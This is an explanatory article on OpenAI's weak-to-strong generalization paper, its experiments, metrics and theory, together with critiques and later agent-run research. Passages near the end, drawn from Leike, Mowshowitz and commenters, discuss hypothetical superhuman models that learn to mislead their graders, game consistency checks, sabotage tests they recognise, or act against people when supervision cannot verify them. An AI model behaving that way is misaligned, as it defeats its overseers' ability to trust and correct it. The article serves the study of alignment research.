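# OpenAI's Weak-to-Strong Generalization Paper and the Superalignment Fast Grants

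## What problem did OpenAI want to study, and how did its experiment work?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI published it on 14 December 2023 and opened a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers the same day. The experiment is an analogy for a situation that OpenAI thought could arise within ten years, in which people have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

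### Why human feedback might stop working

In 2023, developers steered language models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not readily follow instructions, so developers show human raters two or more answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a separate reward model to score answers, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher.

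If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the second is σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for the second answer gives about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the common choice in RLHF according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

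All of this depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk about the paper, Burns and Izmailov (2024) gave the example of a short program that multiplies a number by two. A rater can read the program and reward the model for describing it correctly, or mark the model down for claiming that it multiplies by four. The paper's own example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The rater cannot tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, and cannot check the model's answers to questions about it.

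A reward model does not solve this problem, because its only evidence of what makes a good answer is the raters' choices. It learns from their guesses, and if something regularly fools them, it learns to score that highly. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce more of it. Developers could restrict the training data to answers that people can judge, but they would then have to trust the reward model on answers that people can't, and nobody knew how well it would generalize. Burns saw the problem beginning at OpenAI, which by early 2024 already needed people who could program to rate the code its models wrote.

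### The Superalignment team and its plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, had announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike would co-lead the team, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

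The team planned to first build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher", a model that could do alignment research by itself, rather than have people align a superintelligence directly. People would align this model with the best methods they had and test it for hidden faults. They would then run it on a large amount of computing power so it could work out how to align more capable systems, and repeat the process from there.

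Weak-to-strong methods are meant for the early part of this plan, aligning the first automated researcher. Burns and colleagues expected even that model to be better than people in important respects, so they doubted that RLHF would be enough for it. They also assumed that the gap between supervisor and model would be moderate, for example at most four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in effective computing power. If the first useful automated researcher were much further ahead of its supervisors than that, the case for the plan would be much weaker.

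OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources in reporting that the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, later pursued the team's idea of an automated researcher in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem itself.

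### A small model in place of the human

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Alignment researchers had mostly either studied such models only in theory or with toy problems, or run experiments in which people supervised models less capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment they could run immediately in which the supervisor was less capable than the model it supervised. They used a small model to supervise a large one, as an analogy for humans supervising a superhuman model.

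The substitution makes experiments quick because they need no human raters, and it works with any pair of models and almost any task. Most importantly, the researchers can choose tasks whose correct answers they already have, withhold those answers from the large model during training, and use them afterwards to measure how well it did. With a truly superhuman model on a task beyond human judgement, they would have no correct answers to check against.

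The experiment uses a small model as the supervisor only because it gives imperfect supervision of a kind that researchers can measure. Burns said in the 2024 talk that he expected the weak supervisor to be people in real use. He was correcting a listener who had understood the proposal as a chain in which a small, well-behaved model passes its good behaviour up to a larger one.

This approach also differs from scalable oversight, the family of methods that try to improve supervision by helping people judge outputs too complex to judge unaided, for example by having one model criticise another's work. The weak-to-strong experiment instead tests how well a strong model can perform when trained on supervision whose errors are left uncorrected. OpenAI's plan of July 2023 included both approaches.

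On the face of it, the large model shouldn't do any better than its supervisor, because training rewards it for matching the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. Izmailov pointed out in the talk that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the large model would end up copying the small one exactly, since a large network can contain a copy of a smaller one.

Weak supervision might work because of what the strong model has already learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned a good deal about whether code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task is wanted, not teach it, and labels with many mistakes may be enough for that. The paper calls this elicitation, which means drawing out what the strong model has already learned. Burns applied the same idea to honesty. He argued that if a model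 is deceiving its users, it should have the information that it is doing so, and the supervisor's job is to get the model to report it.

Both arguments are plausible, and in a preview talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns admitted to having both intuitions. Neither argument settles how a real model will behave when it trains on a finite set of flawed labels, so the question needed an experiment.

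### The procedure

The researchers used base models, meaning models that had been through pretraining only, from the GPT-4 family. The largest was GPT-4 itself, and its pretraining had taken about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest. For each task and each pair of models they worked through the same steps:

1. They split the training data in half and finetuned the small model on one half, using ground truth, that is, the correct labels. Finetuning is further training on a particular task. This produced the weak supervisor.
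2. They had the weak supervisor label the other half. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
3. They finetuned the large model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student, and its training labels came only from the supervisor.
4. They finetuned a fresh copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its training labels are right.

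The split in step 1 matters because a model can partly memorise its training examples, so the weak supervisor's labels would have been unrealistically good if it had labelled its own training data. On the language tasks, the researchers also kept related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. For these tasks, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities, such as "70% likely to be correct", rather than on yes-or-no labels.

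The researchers then scored all three models against correct answers on a separate test set. They had looked at such scores many times while developing their methods, so they could have unintentionally tuned the methods to the test. To guard against that, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

The researchers ran the procedure in three settings. The broadest was a set of 22 public language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. They converted each benchmark into a yes/no task. For example, they turned a multiple-choice science question into items that each pair the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. They used equal numbers of yes and no items, so guessing scores 50%.

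Chess puzzles were a harder test of the idea because the model has to produce an answer instead of approving one. It reads the moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and 5,000 more served as the test. The models' pretraining data already included games between fairly strong players, though the moves in those games were not always the best available.

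The last setting was closest to OpenAI's concern. It used the company's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models, in which human raters had compared pairs of answers. The weak supervisor was a small reward model, and the student had to become a better one. The researchers did not train an assistant against the student's scores. The correct label was the answer that a rater preferred, which is a weaker kind of "ground truth" than in chess. Students gained most over their supervisors on the language tasks and did worst on this preference data.

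In the paper's best-known comparison, a "GPT-2-level" model supervises GPT-4. This supervisor was a small member of the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 and roughly the ability of GPT-2. It was not GPT-2 itself, which OpenAI released in 2019. Burns and colleagues state in a footnote that their series of models excludes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two are easy to confuse, probably in part because Burns and Izmailov used "GPT-2 supervising GPT-4" as shorthand. The code that OpenAI released with the paper may also have contributed, since its examples do run on the real GPT-2. The difference matters somewhat because two models that learned from the same text may make more similar mistakes than two models that did not.

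### Measuring the gain

To compare results across tasks, the paper uses a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) ÷ (ceiling score − weak score)

The denominator is the performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and the numerator is how much of that gap the student closed. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

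A smaller image experiment in the paper's appendix shows the arithmetic. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that Sutskever helped create, and the task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The students used features from two networks, a ResNet-50 and the stronger ViT-B/8, which had learned to represent images without category labels through a method called DINO. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They then tested the classifiers on 10,000 other images.

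| DINO network | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 ÷ 18.3, about 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 ÷ 7.1, about 58% |

Both students beat the supervisor whose labels they trained on. The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the other student and improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as much, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher and more of its ability went unused. Because PGR is a ratio, a high value can mean that the student did very well or that it had little room to improve.

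A small gap also makes PGR more sensitive to small changes in accuracy. A change of one percentage point in accuracy moves the ResNet-50 student's PGR by about 14 points and the ViT-B/8 student's by 5 to 6. On a language task like those Izmailov described in the talk, with a supervisor at about 62% and a ceiling at about 90%, the same change would move PGR by less than 4 points.

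## How much of the strong model's ability did weak labels recover?

Strong students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task. The table gives the PGR for naive finetuning, which trains the student on the weak labels with no further technique.

| Setting | Low end | High end | Effect of a larger student |
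|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | above 20%, even across the widest gaps | often above 50%, for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0, with the weakest supervisors | above 40%, across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Preference data | usually about 10% | almost never above 20% | little change |

The encouraging results are on the language tasks, where larger students made better use of the same flawed labels. But the ability to do these tasks may have been easy to draw out of a large model. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt instead of finetuning the model. When the examples had correct answers, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as models finetuned on correct labels. When the answers came from the weak supervisor, the largest students matched or beat naive finetuning. If five examples, some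 with wrong answers, are enough, the model could probably already do most of the task.

In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, and with the smallest supervisors accuracy hardly rose, however large the student was. The students had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles before finetuning, and the larger ones solved more. Burns and colleagues found that training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse than they had been before finetuning. PGR doesn't show this decline because it compares students with their supervisors without accounting for the students' accuracy before finetuning.

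The preference data gave the worst results, which Burns and colleagues took as evidence that RLHF without new techniques "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models. They changed this to "may" in the version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. "May" fits the evidence better, since they never used the reward models to train an assistant.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

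To make students less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a second training term that rewards the student for sticking to its own prediction. For a yes/no question x, the full loss is:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction hardened to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the prediction equals its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. The two terms are equivalent to training on a single blended target:

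target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x)

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, which is closer to no, and the student predicts 0.8, which is closer to yes. Naive finetuning pushes the student's prediction down towards 0.3, and so towards no. With the confidence loss and α = 0.75, the student's 0.8 is converted to a hard label of 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

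The loss pulls the student toward its own hardened prediction whether or not that prediction is right. If the student had started at 0.1, its prediction would have hardened to 0 and the target would have been 0.075. The method therefore depends on the student learning roughly the right task before its own predictions carry much weight. Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so training began with the weak labels alone.

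They also chose the cutoff for hardening so that exactly half of the predictions in each batch became 1. This relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are yes. It made little difference in most cases but a significant difference in a few. The method is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. On many of the datasets, the student recovered almost the entire performance gap. Small students did slightly worse than with naive finetuning, and the method helped little or did harm when the gap between the models was small. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

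The 25% differs from the "about half" that Burns and colleagues report in their introduction for naive finetuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. They give nearly 80% as the improved result in both places, so the confidence loss appears to add about 55 percentage points of PGR to the first figure and about 30 to the second.

In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". Further down the page, they specified that the student typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and that the method still didn't work on preference data. "Most" fairly describes a PGR near 80% on yes/no benchmark questions, but not how much of GPT-4's general ability the method recovered.

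Even on those questions, a student with a high PGR can still perform clearly worse than the ceiling. If the supervisor's accuracy is 62% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 80% puts the student at 84.4%. The student then gets 15.6% of the questions wrong instead of 10%, which is 56% more mistakes.

Researchers who tried the confidence loss on smaller models found much less benefit. In *weak to strong*, a report from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement from the loss for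 GPT-2 students on a dataset of harmlessness preferences. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at such sizes, and their evidence for a large gain comes from the biggest models in OpenAI's own series.

### Smaller steps and better preparation

For chess, Burns and colleagues used a different remedy called bootstrapping. Naive finetuning had worked fairly well there across small gaps between models and badly across large ones, so they replaced one large step with several small ones. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for the first of two intermediate models, the first labelled new puzzles for the second, larger one, and the second labelled new puzzles for the final student. The Superalignment team's plan relied on the same idea.

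Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with naive finetuning. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks and none on preference data. That makes sense, because PGR in those settings did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less for small steps to fix.

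Later work suggests that chaining helps much more when somebody removes bad labels along the way. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ran a chess chain using Qwen3 models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion. They also trained a filter, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and estimates whether its move is correct, and kept only the moves that the filter trusted most. The final model solved these shares of the test puzzles:

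| Training labels for the 14-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Smallest model's labels, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered chain | 39.1% |
| Smallest model's labels, filtered | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 48.2% |
| Same number of correct labels | 40.0% |

The filtered chain beat training on correct labels mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles selected from the smallest model's labels but substituted the official answers, the student still solved 43.6%. The filter was trained on puzzles with known answers, so the method needs some reliable labels to begin with. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter that needed none, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they reached about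 70% to 80%.

For preference data, Burns and colleagues suspected that a base model does not clearly represent which of two answers is better after pretraining. Before training the student on weak labels, they therefore used generative finetuning, which trained it to predict the text of the dataset's conversations, including both good and bad answers but not the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some of the answers could have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

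When they combined this with early stopping, PGR on preference data reached about 30% to 40%. They chose the stopping point by checking the student against the true labels during training, which would be impossible in real use. The result therefore shows how much the student was losing by training too long, but it isn't evidence for a usable method.

Preference data has remained hard for hand-designed methods. Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a public preference dataset with small models, and the best PGR was 0.23. Their AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, results improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

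### Why students outperform their supervisors

The benefit of stopping early suggests that students first learn the task and then learn the supervisor's mistakes. On preference data with a wide gap between the models, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then start to fall well before the student had gone through the training data once. The student was picking up patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions, not memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

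Stopping training at the best moment, again chosen using the true labels, improved PGR by about 5 percentage points on preference data and 15 on language tasks. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which doesn't require true labels, fell about 10 points short of that on language tasks. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the shortfall was about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the confidence loss works partly by keeping the student from learning the supervisor's errors.

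Burns and colleagues also measured copying directly by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. In all three settings, naive students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

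Larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, despite their greater capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited.

Evidence also suggests that weak labels bring out the right concept even when the student's answers still contain copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier to read answers from a model's internal activations. Its accuracy rose from 72% on the base model to 78% after the model was finetuned on weak labels, which means that finetuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. A model fully finetuned on correct labels reached 82%.

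Theoretical work supports the idea that students gain by failing to imitate the weak labels fully. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed within a mathematical framework that a student's improvement corresponds to its misfit, or how badly it reproduces those labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small network of the type used for images as it learned from a simpler one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse, much as in OpenAI's experiments. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the gain to a shortage of either weakly labelled examples or width in the student network. The shortage must be severe enough to stop the student from learning the teacher's errors, but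 still allow it to learn the correct pattern. These systems are much simpler than GPT-4, so the results show that such mechanisms are possible but don't establish which of them operated in OpenAI's models.

How much the student gains depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as on its accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a small mathematical example with two cases, in both of which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. The student's error is 6 when it can represent that part and 3 when it can't, because it then filters that part out.

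Burns and colleagues had tested the same point on science questions, using simple classifiers on top of one model's internal features. They gave the weak classifiers only some of the features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce every weak classifier exactly. The student improved very little on its supervisors. They then flipped correct answers at random to make labels as accurate as the weak classifiers' labels, and the student did much better than these labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so with enough examples they tend to cancel out.

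A mixed case separated the effects of random errors and learnable mistakes. The researchers took labels from a classifier that used 300 features and added random errors to them. The student recovered only to about the accuracy of the original classifier, because it removed the random errors but kept the classifier's learnable mistakes.

On the language datasets, the researchers also created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors, and the results varied widely. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest questions, students picked up the errors much faster than they picked up a real weak model's. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

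Real supervisors are more likely to make patterned mistakes than random ones. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied mistakes caused by misleading cues, such as recognising cows by the pasture behind them. They compared the share of unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data it labels for the student. In their theory, if the two shares are equal, the student outperforms its supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve however many labels it gets. Experiments on image datasets with this kind of imbalance supported the theory.

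Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of learnable errors by showing the student the supervisor's answer. They ended every prompt with a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, followed by a question asking what the student thought. The student could match its supervisor perfectly by repeating the stated judgment, a crude stand-in for a superhuman model that can easily predict what people will say. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still produced gains on several tasks, but with an uncertainty of ±0.108, its average was indistinguishable from zero.

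## Do the results hold up, and do they carry over to people supervising smarter AI?

Researchers outside OpenAI, including those at EleutherAI, have reproduced the basic effect with openly available models, so it isn't specific to the GPT-4 family. It's much less clear whether the effect would carry over to human supervisors, because people differ from small language models in ways that probably made OpenAI's results look better than they would with people supervising. Few people work on the question; the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers.

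### The student has to know the task already

If weak labels work by bringing out something the student learned in pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should gain nothing from them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on snapshots that the developers of two open models saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. A model of about one billion parameters from the same family labelled which answer in each pair was more helpful or more harmless, and the researchers trained each snapshot on those labels.

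The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later snapshots did, and then accuracy levelled off. This fits the view that the supervisor only draws out knowledge the student already has.

Students also did better when a linear classifier could read the right answer from the snapshot's internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance, and it predicted success better than the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The correlation is less striking than it looks, because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen snapshot, and such a student can use only what a linear classifier can read.

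### What the mathematics guarantees

Theorists have tried to work out when a student is certain to beat its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues proved a guarantee for tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answers, and misfit as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's:

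student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

In the proof, each possible set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the error between them. The sets of answers the student could learn form a region, and training takes the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the correct answers lie inside the region and that the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line from the student to the supervisor then meets the line from the student to the correct answers at an angle of 90 degrees or more, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

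Without these assumptions, disagreement is not evidence of improvement, since a student that guessed at random would also disagree with its supervisor often. Misfit counts as a gain only if the student has matched the supervisor as closely as it can and was capable of producing the correct answers. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, giving the student worse internal features than the supervisor, the misfit corresponded to the accuracy the student lost. Disagreement alone therefore does not show whether the student gained or lost accuracy.

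OpenAI's experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. The language and preference tasks were classification, which the theorem doesn't cover. The set of functions a student can learn is convex when only the last linear layer is trained, but generally not when the whole network is finetuned. Real students also learn from a limited number of examples and may be unable to represent the correct answers exactly, and both loosen the bound.

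The formula was loose in one of the paper's own tests, on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Charikar and colleagues tried eight supervisors, and the student's average error was always higher than the formula predicted (the supervisor's error minus the misfit), in one case 1.07 against 0.90. The formula still helped in choosing among the students, since the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

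In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later derived a similar inequality for classification with cross-entropy, the kind of loss OpenAI used on its language tasks. They measured misfit with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) assume that most wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence. If the student usually gives similar inputs the same answer, it can't copy a mistake without also getting some of the neighbours wrong, so copying mistakes makes it fit the labels worse overall.

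Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude supervisor that labels any review containing "incredible" positive and any containing "horrible" negative. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, in which case it does no better than the supervisor. A student that starts from a good representation of whole sentences does better than the rule and can also judge reviews that contain neither word. They also show that researchers can check the neighbour assumption on a finite dataset, which makes it more practical than an assumption about everything a network could learn.

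A student can also become more accurate without giving trustworthy confidence levels. This matters for human supervisors because someone who can't check an answer may have little besides the model's confidence to judge it by. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For yes/no questions, their result implies that the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e⁻ᵈ), where d is the KL divergence between the student's and supervisor's predictions. With d = 0.01 the limit is about 10 percentage points, and with d = 0.1 it is about 31, which is too loose to be very useful.

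A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too. Imitation also limits accuracy. In the same paper, Yao and colleagues show that a student can improve less when it disagrees less with its supervisor, even though training aims to reduce that disagreement. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to one billion parameters on harmlessness preferences, with 4,000 examples each for training on correct labels, weak supervision and testing. Better supervisors produced more accurate students, but larger students tended to be worse calibrated.

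### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues concede two important differences between their experiment and people supervising smarter AI. Either could make their results too optimistic.

The first is that future models may find human errors easy to imitate. Language models learn from so much human writing that a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what a person would say about almost anything. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting small models' answers. A model trained on human labels could learn to predict what the rater would say instead of what is true, because that would fit the labels better wherever the rater was wrong. When OpenAI put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests how damaging this could be.

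People also make different mistakes than small models do. If people who learned to judge ordinary code had to judge code far beyond their experience, they would probably face the kind of mismatch that shrinks the gain in Liu, Dong and Lei's theory.

The second difference, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the students' pretraining data already included examples of people doing these tasks well. GPT-4's data, for example, very likely contained science questions similar to those in the benchmarks. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might be things it worked out during training that appear nowhere in human writing, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought leakage probably explained much of the result, since GPT-4 could do many of the tasks with five examples in its prompt.

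The AlexNet experiment partly answers this, because its students had learned to represent images without category labels. But people can already sort photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can draw out knowledge that people lack. The work on Pythia and OLMo snapshots has the same limitation, because people often write about helpfulness and harm, and a model can learn those concepts from what they write.

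In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter questioned whether anyone should want the student to overrule its supervisor. If people train an AI on their preferences, the commenter reasoned, it sounds like good news when the AI adopts them unchanged. Disagreement is desirable only when people know what outcome they want but can't tell which action would bring it about. In that case, the commenter argued, raters would be choosing almost at random between two options they didn't understand, and developers would surely notice and stop. The commenter thought it would be better to train the model to follow instructions on tasks people can judge, and then tell it what they want.

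This is a good objection to collecting preference labels on incomprehensible actions, but it doesn't remove the need for generalization. The model would still have to follow instructions on tasks where nobody could check that it had. The commenter expected that it would, unless it was already deceiving people, because following instructions everywhere is a more natural lesson than following them only on human-level tasks. The commenter also doubted that OpenAI's reward-model experiment captured the relevant case, because it isn't obvious that the small model had the right values and merely failed to understand the answers.

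Burns and colleagues defend the setup as an improvement on earlier experiments but don't claim the analogy is finished. They propose checking it by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are similar. They also suggest testing whether the methods make today's models easier to align, for example by training GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision. Because alignment researchers often put usefulness today ahead of resemblance to the future problem, they add that such usefulness is not enough.

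### The assumptions behind the plan

Even if the analogy were perfect, a high PGR would not by itself make a superhuman model safe. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues list their plan's other assumptions, which they say they don't consider valid by default.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" assumes that a pretrained base model will be very intelligent but won't have long-term goals of its own, so it won't be deceiving people before finetuning starts. The experiments can't test this. The student models failed because they learned the wrong thing from bad labels, and nothing in the setup gave them a reason to withhold a correct answer.

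Leike acknowledged the danger in a follow-up post, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quotes in *AI #43*, a weekly AI newsletter. Using the method on questions that nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to act against them. Leike proposed checking a model's claims against each other in many ways, so that only an extremely consistent liar could pass.

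Mowshowitz agreed that consistency is often easier to check than truth, but warned that training against such checks also selects for models that learn to pass them without being truthful. He expected small, regular errors in the training labels to teach a model what its graders believe, which would differ more from the truth on harder questions. If he is right, weak labels could fail on questions people can't check even if they work well on all the questions people can.

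A commenter on the newsletter proposed testing the methods on the powerful models themselves, in subjects similar to alignment research. The test could use string theory, for instance, with experts withholding the answers until the end. This would make the gap between the test and the real task much smaller. The commenter expected it to work reasonably well unless the model was scheming, in which case it could recognise the test and sabotage it.

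The plan also needs capabilities to rise gradually, so that people have somewhat superhuman models for long enough to finish solving alignment before those models cause a catastrophe or start rapidly improving themselves. A sudden jump would break the assumption that the gap between supervisor and model will be no more than about four orders of magnitude. OpenAI's models spanned seven, so the experiments cover a gap of that nominal size, but they don't show that the gap between a person and the first automated researcher would be that small.

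Mowshowitz thought the target of four orders of magnitude showed unjustified faith in scaling laws, because superintelligence might require ten or more. He also doubted that models at or above human level would refrain from improving themselves. If those models improved faster than they solved alignment, OpenAI's plan would fail even with good weak-to-strong methods.

Another assumption is that people can align the first automated researcher without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter replied that the automated researcher would probably have to settle them later, and asked how people would know whether it had succeeded. Another suggested limiting such a system to uncontroversial work, such as extending human life. That would avoid some of the problem, but it is less ambitious than aligning superintelligence.

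### Giving the problem to AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published the study in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on the weak-to-strong problem. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Some test examples came from different datasets than the training examples.

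Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 by hand. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days to improve on it, for a total of about 800 hours and a cost of roughly $18,000. They proposed ideas, trained models and shared their code and findings through a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, which means the student it trained did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels.

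The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

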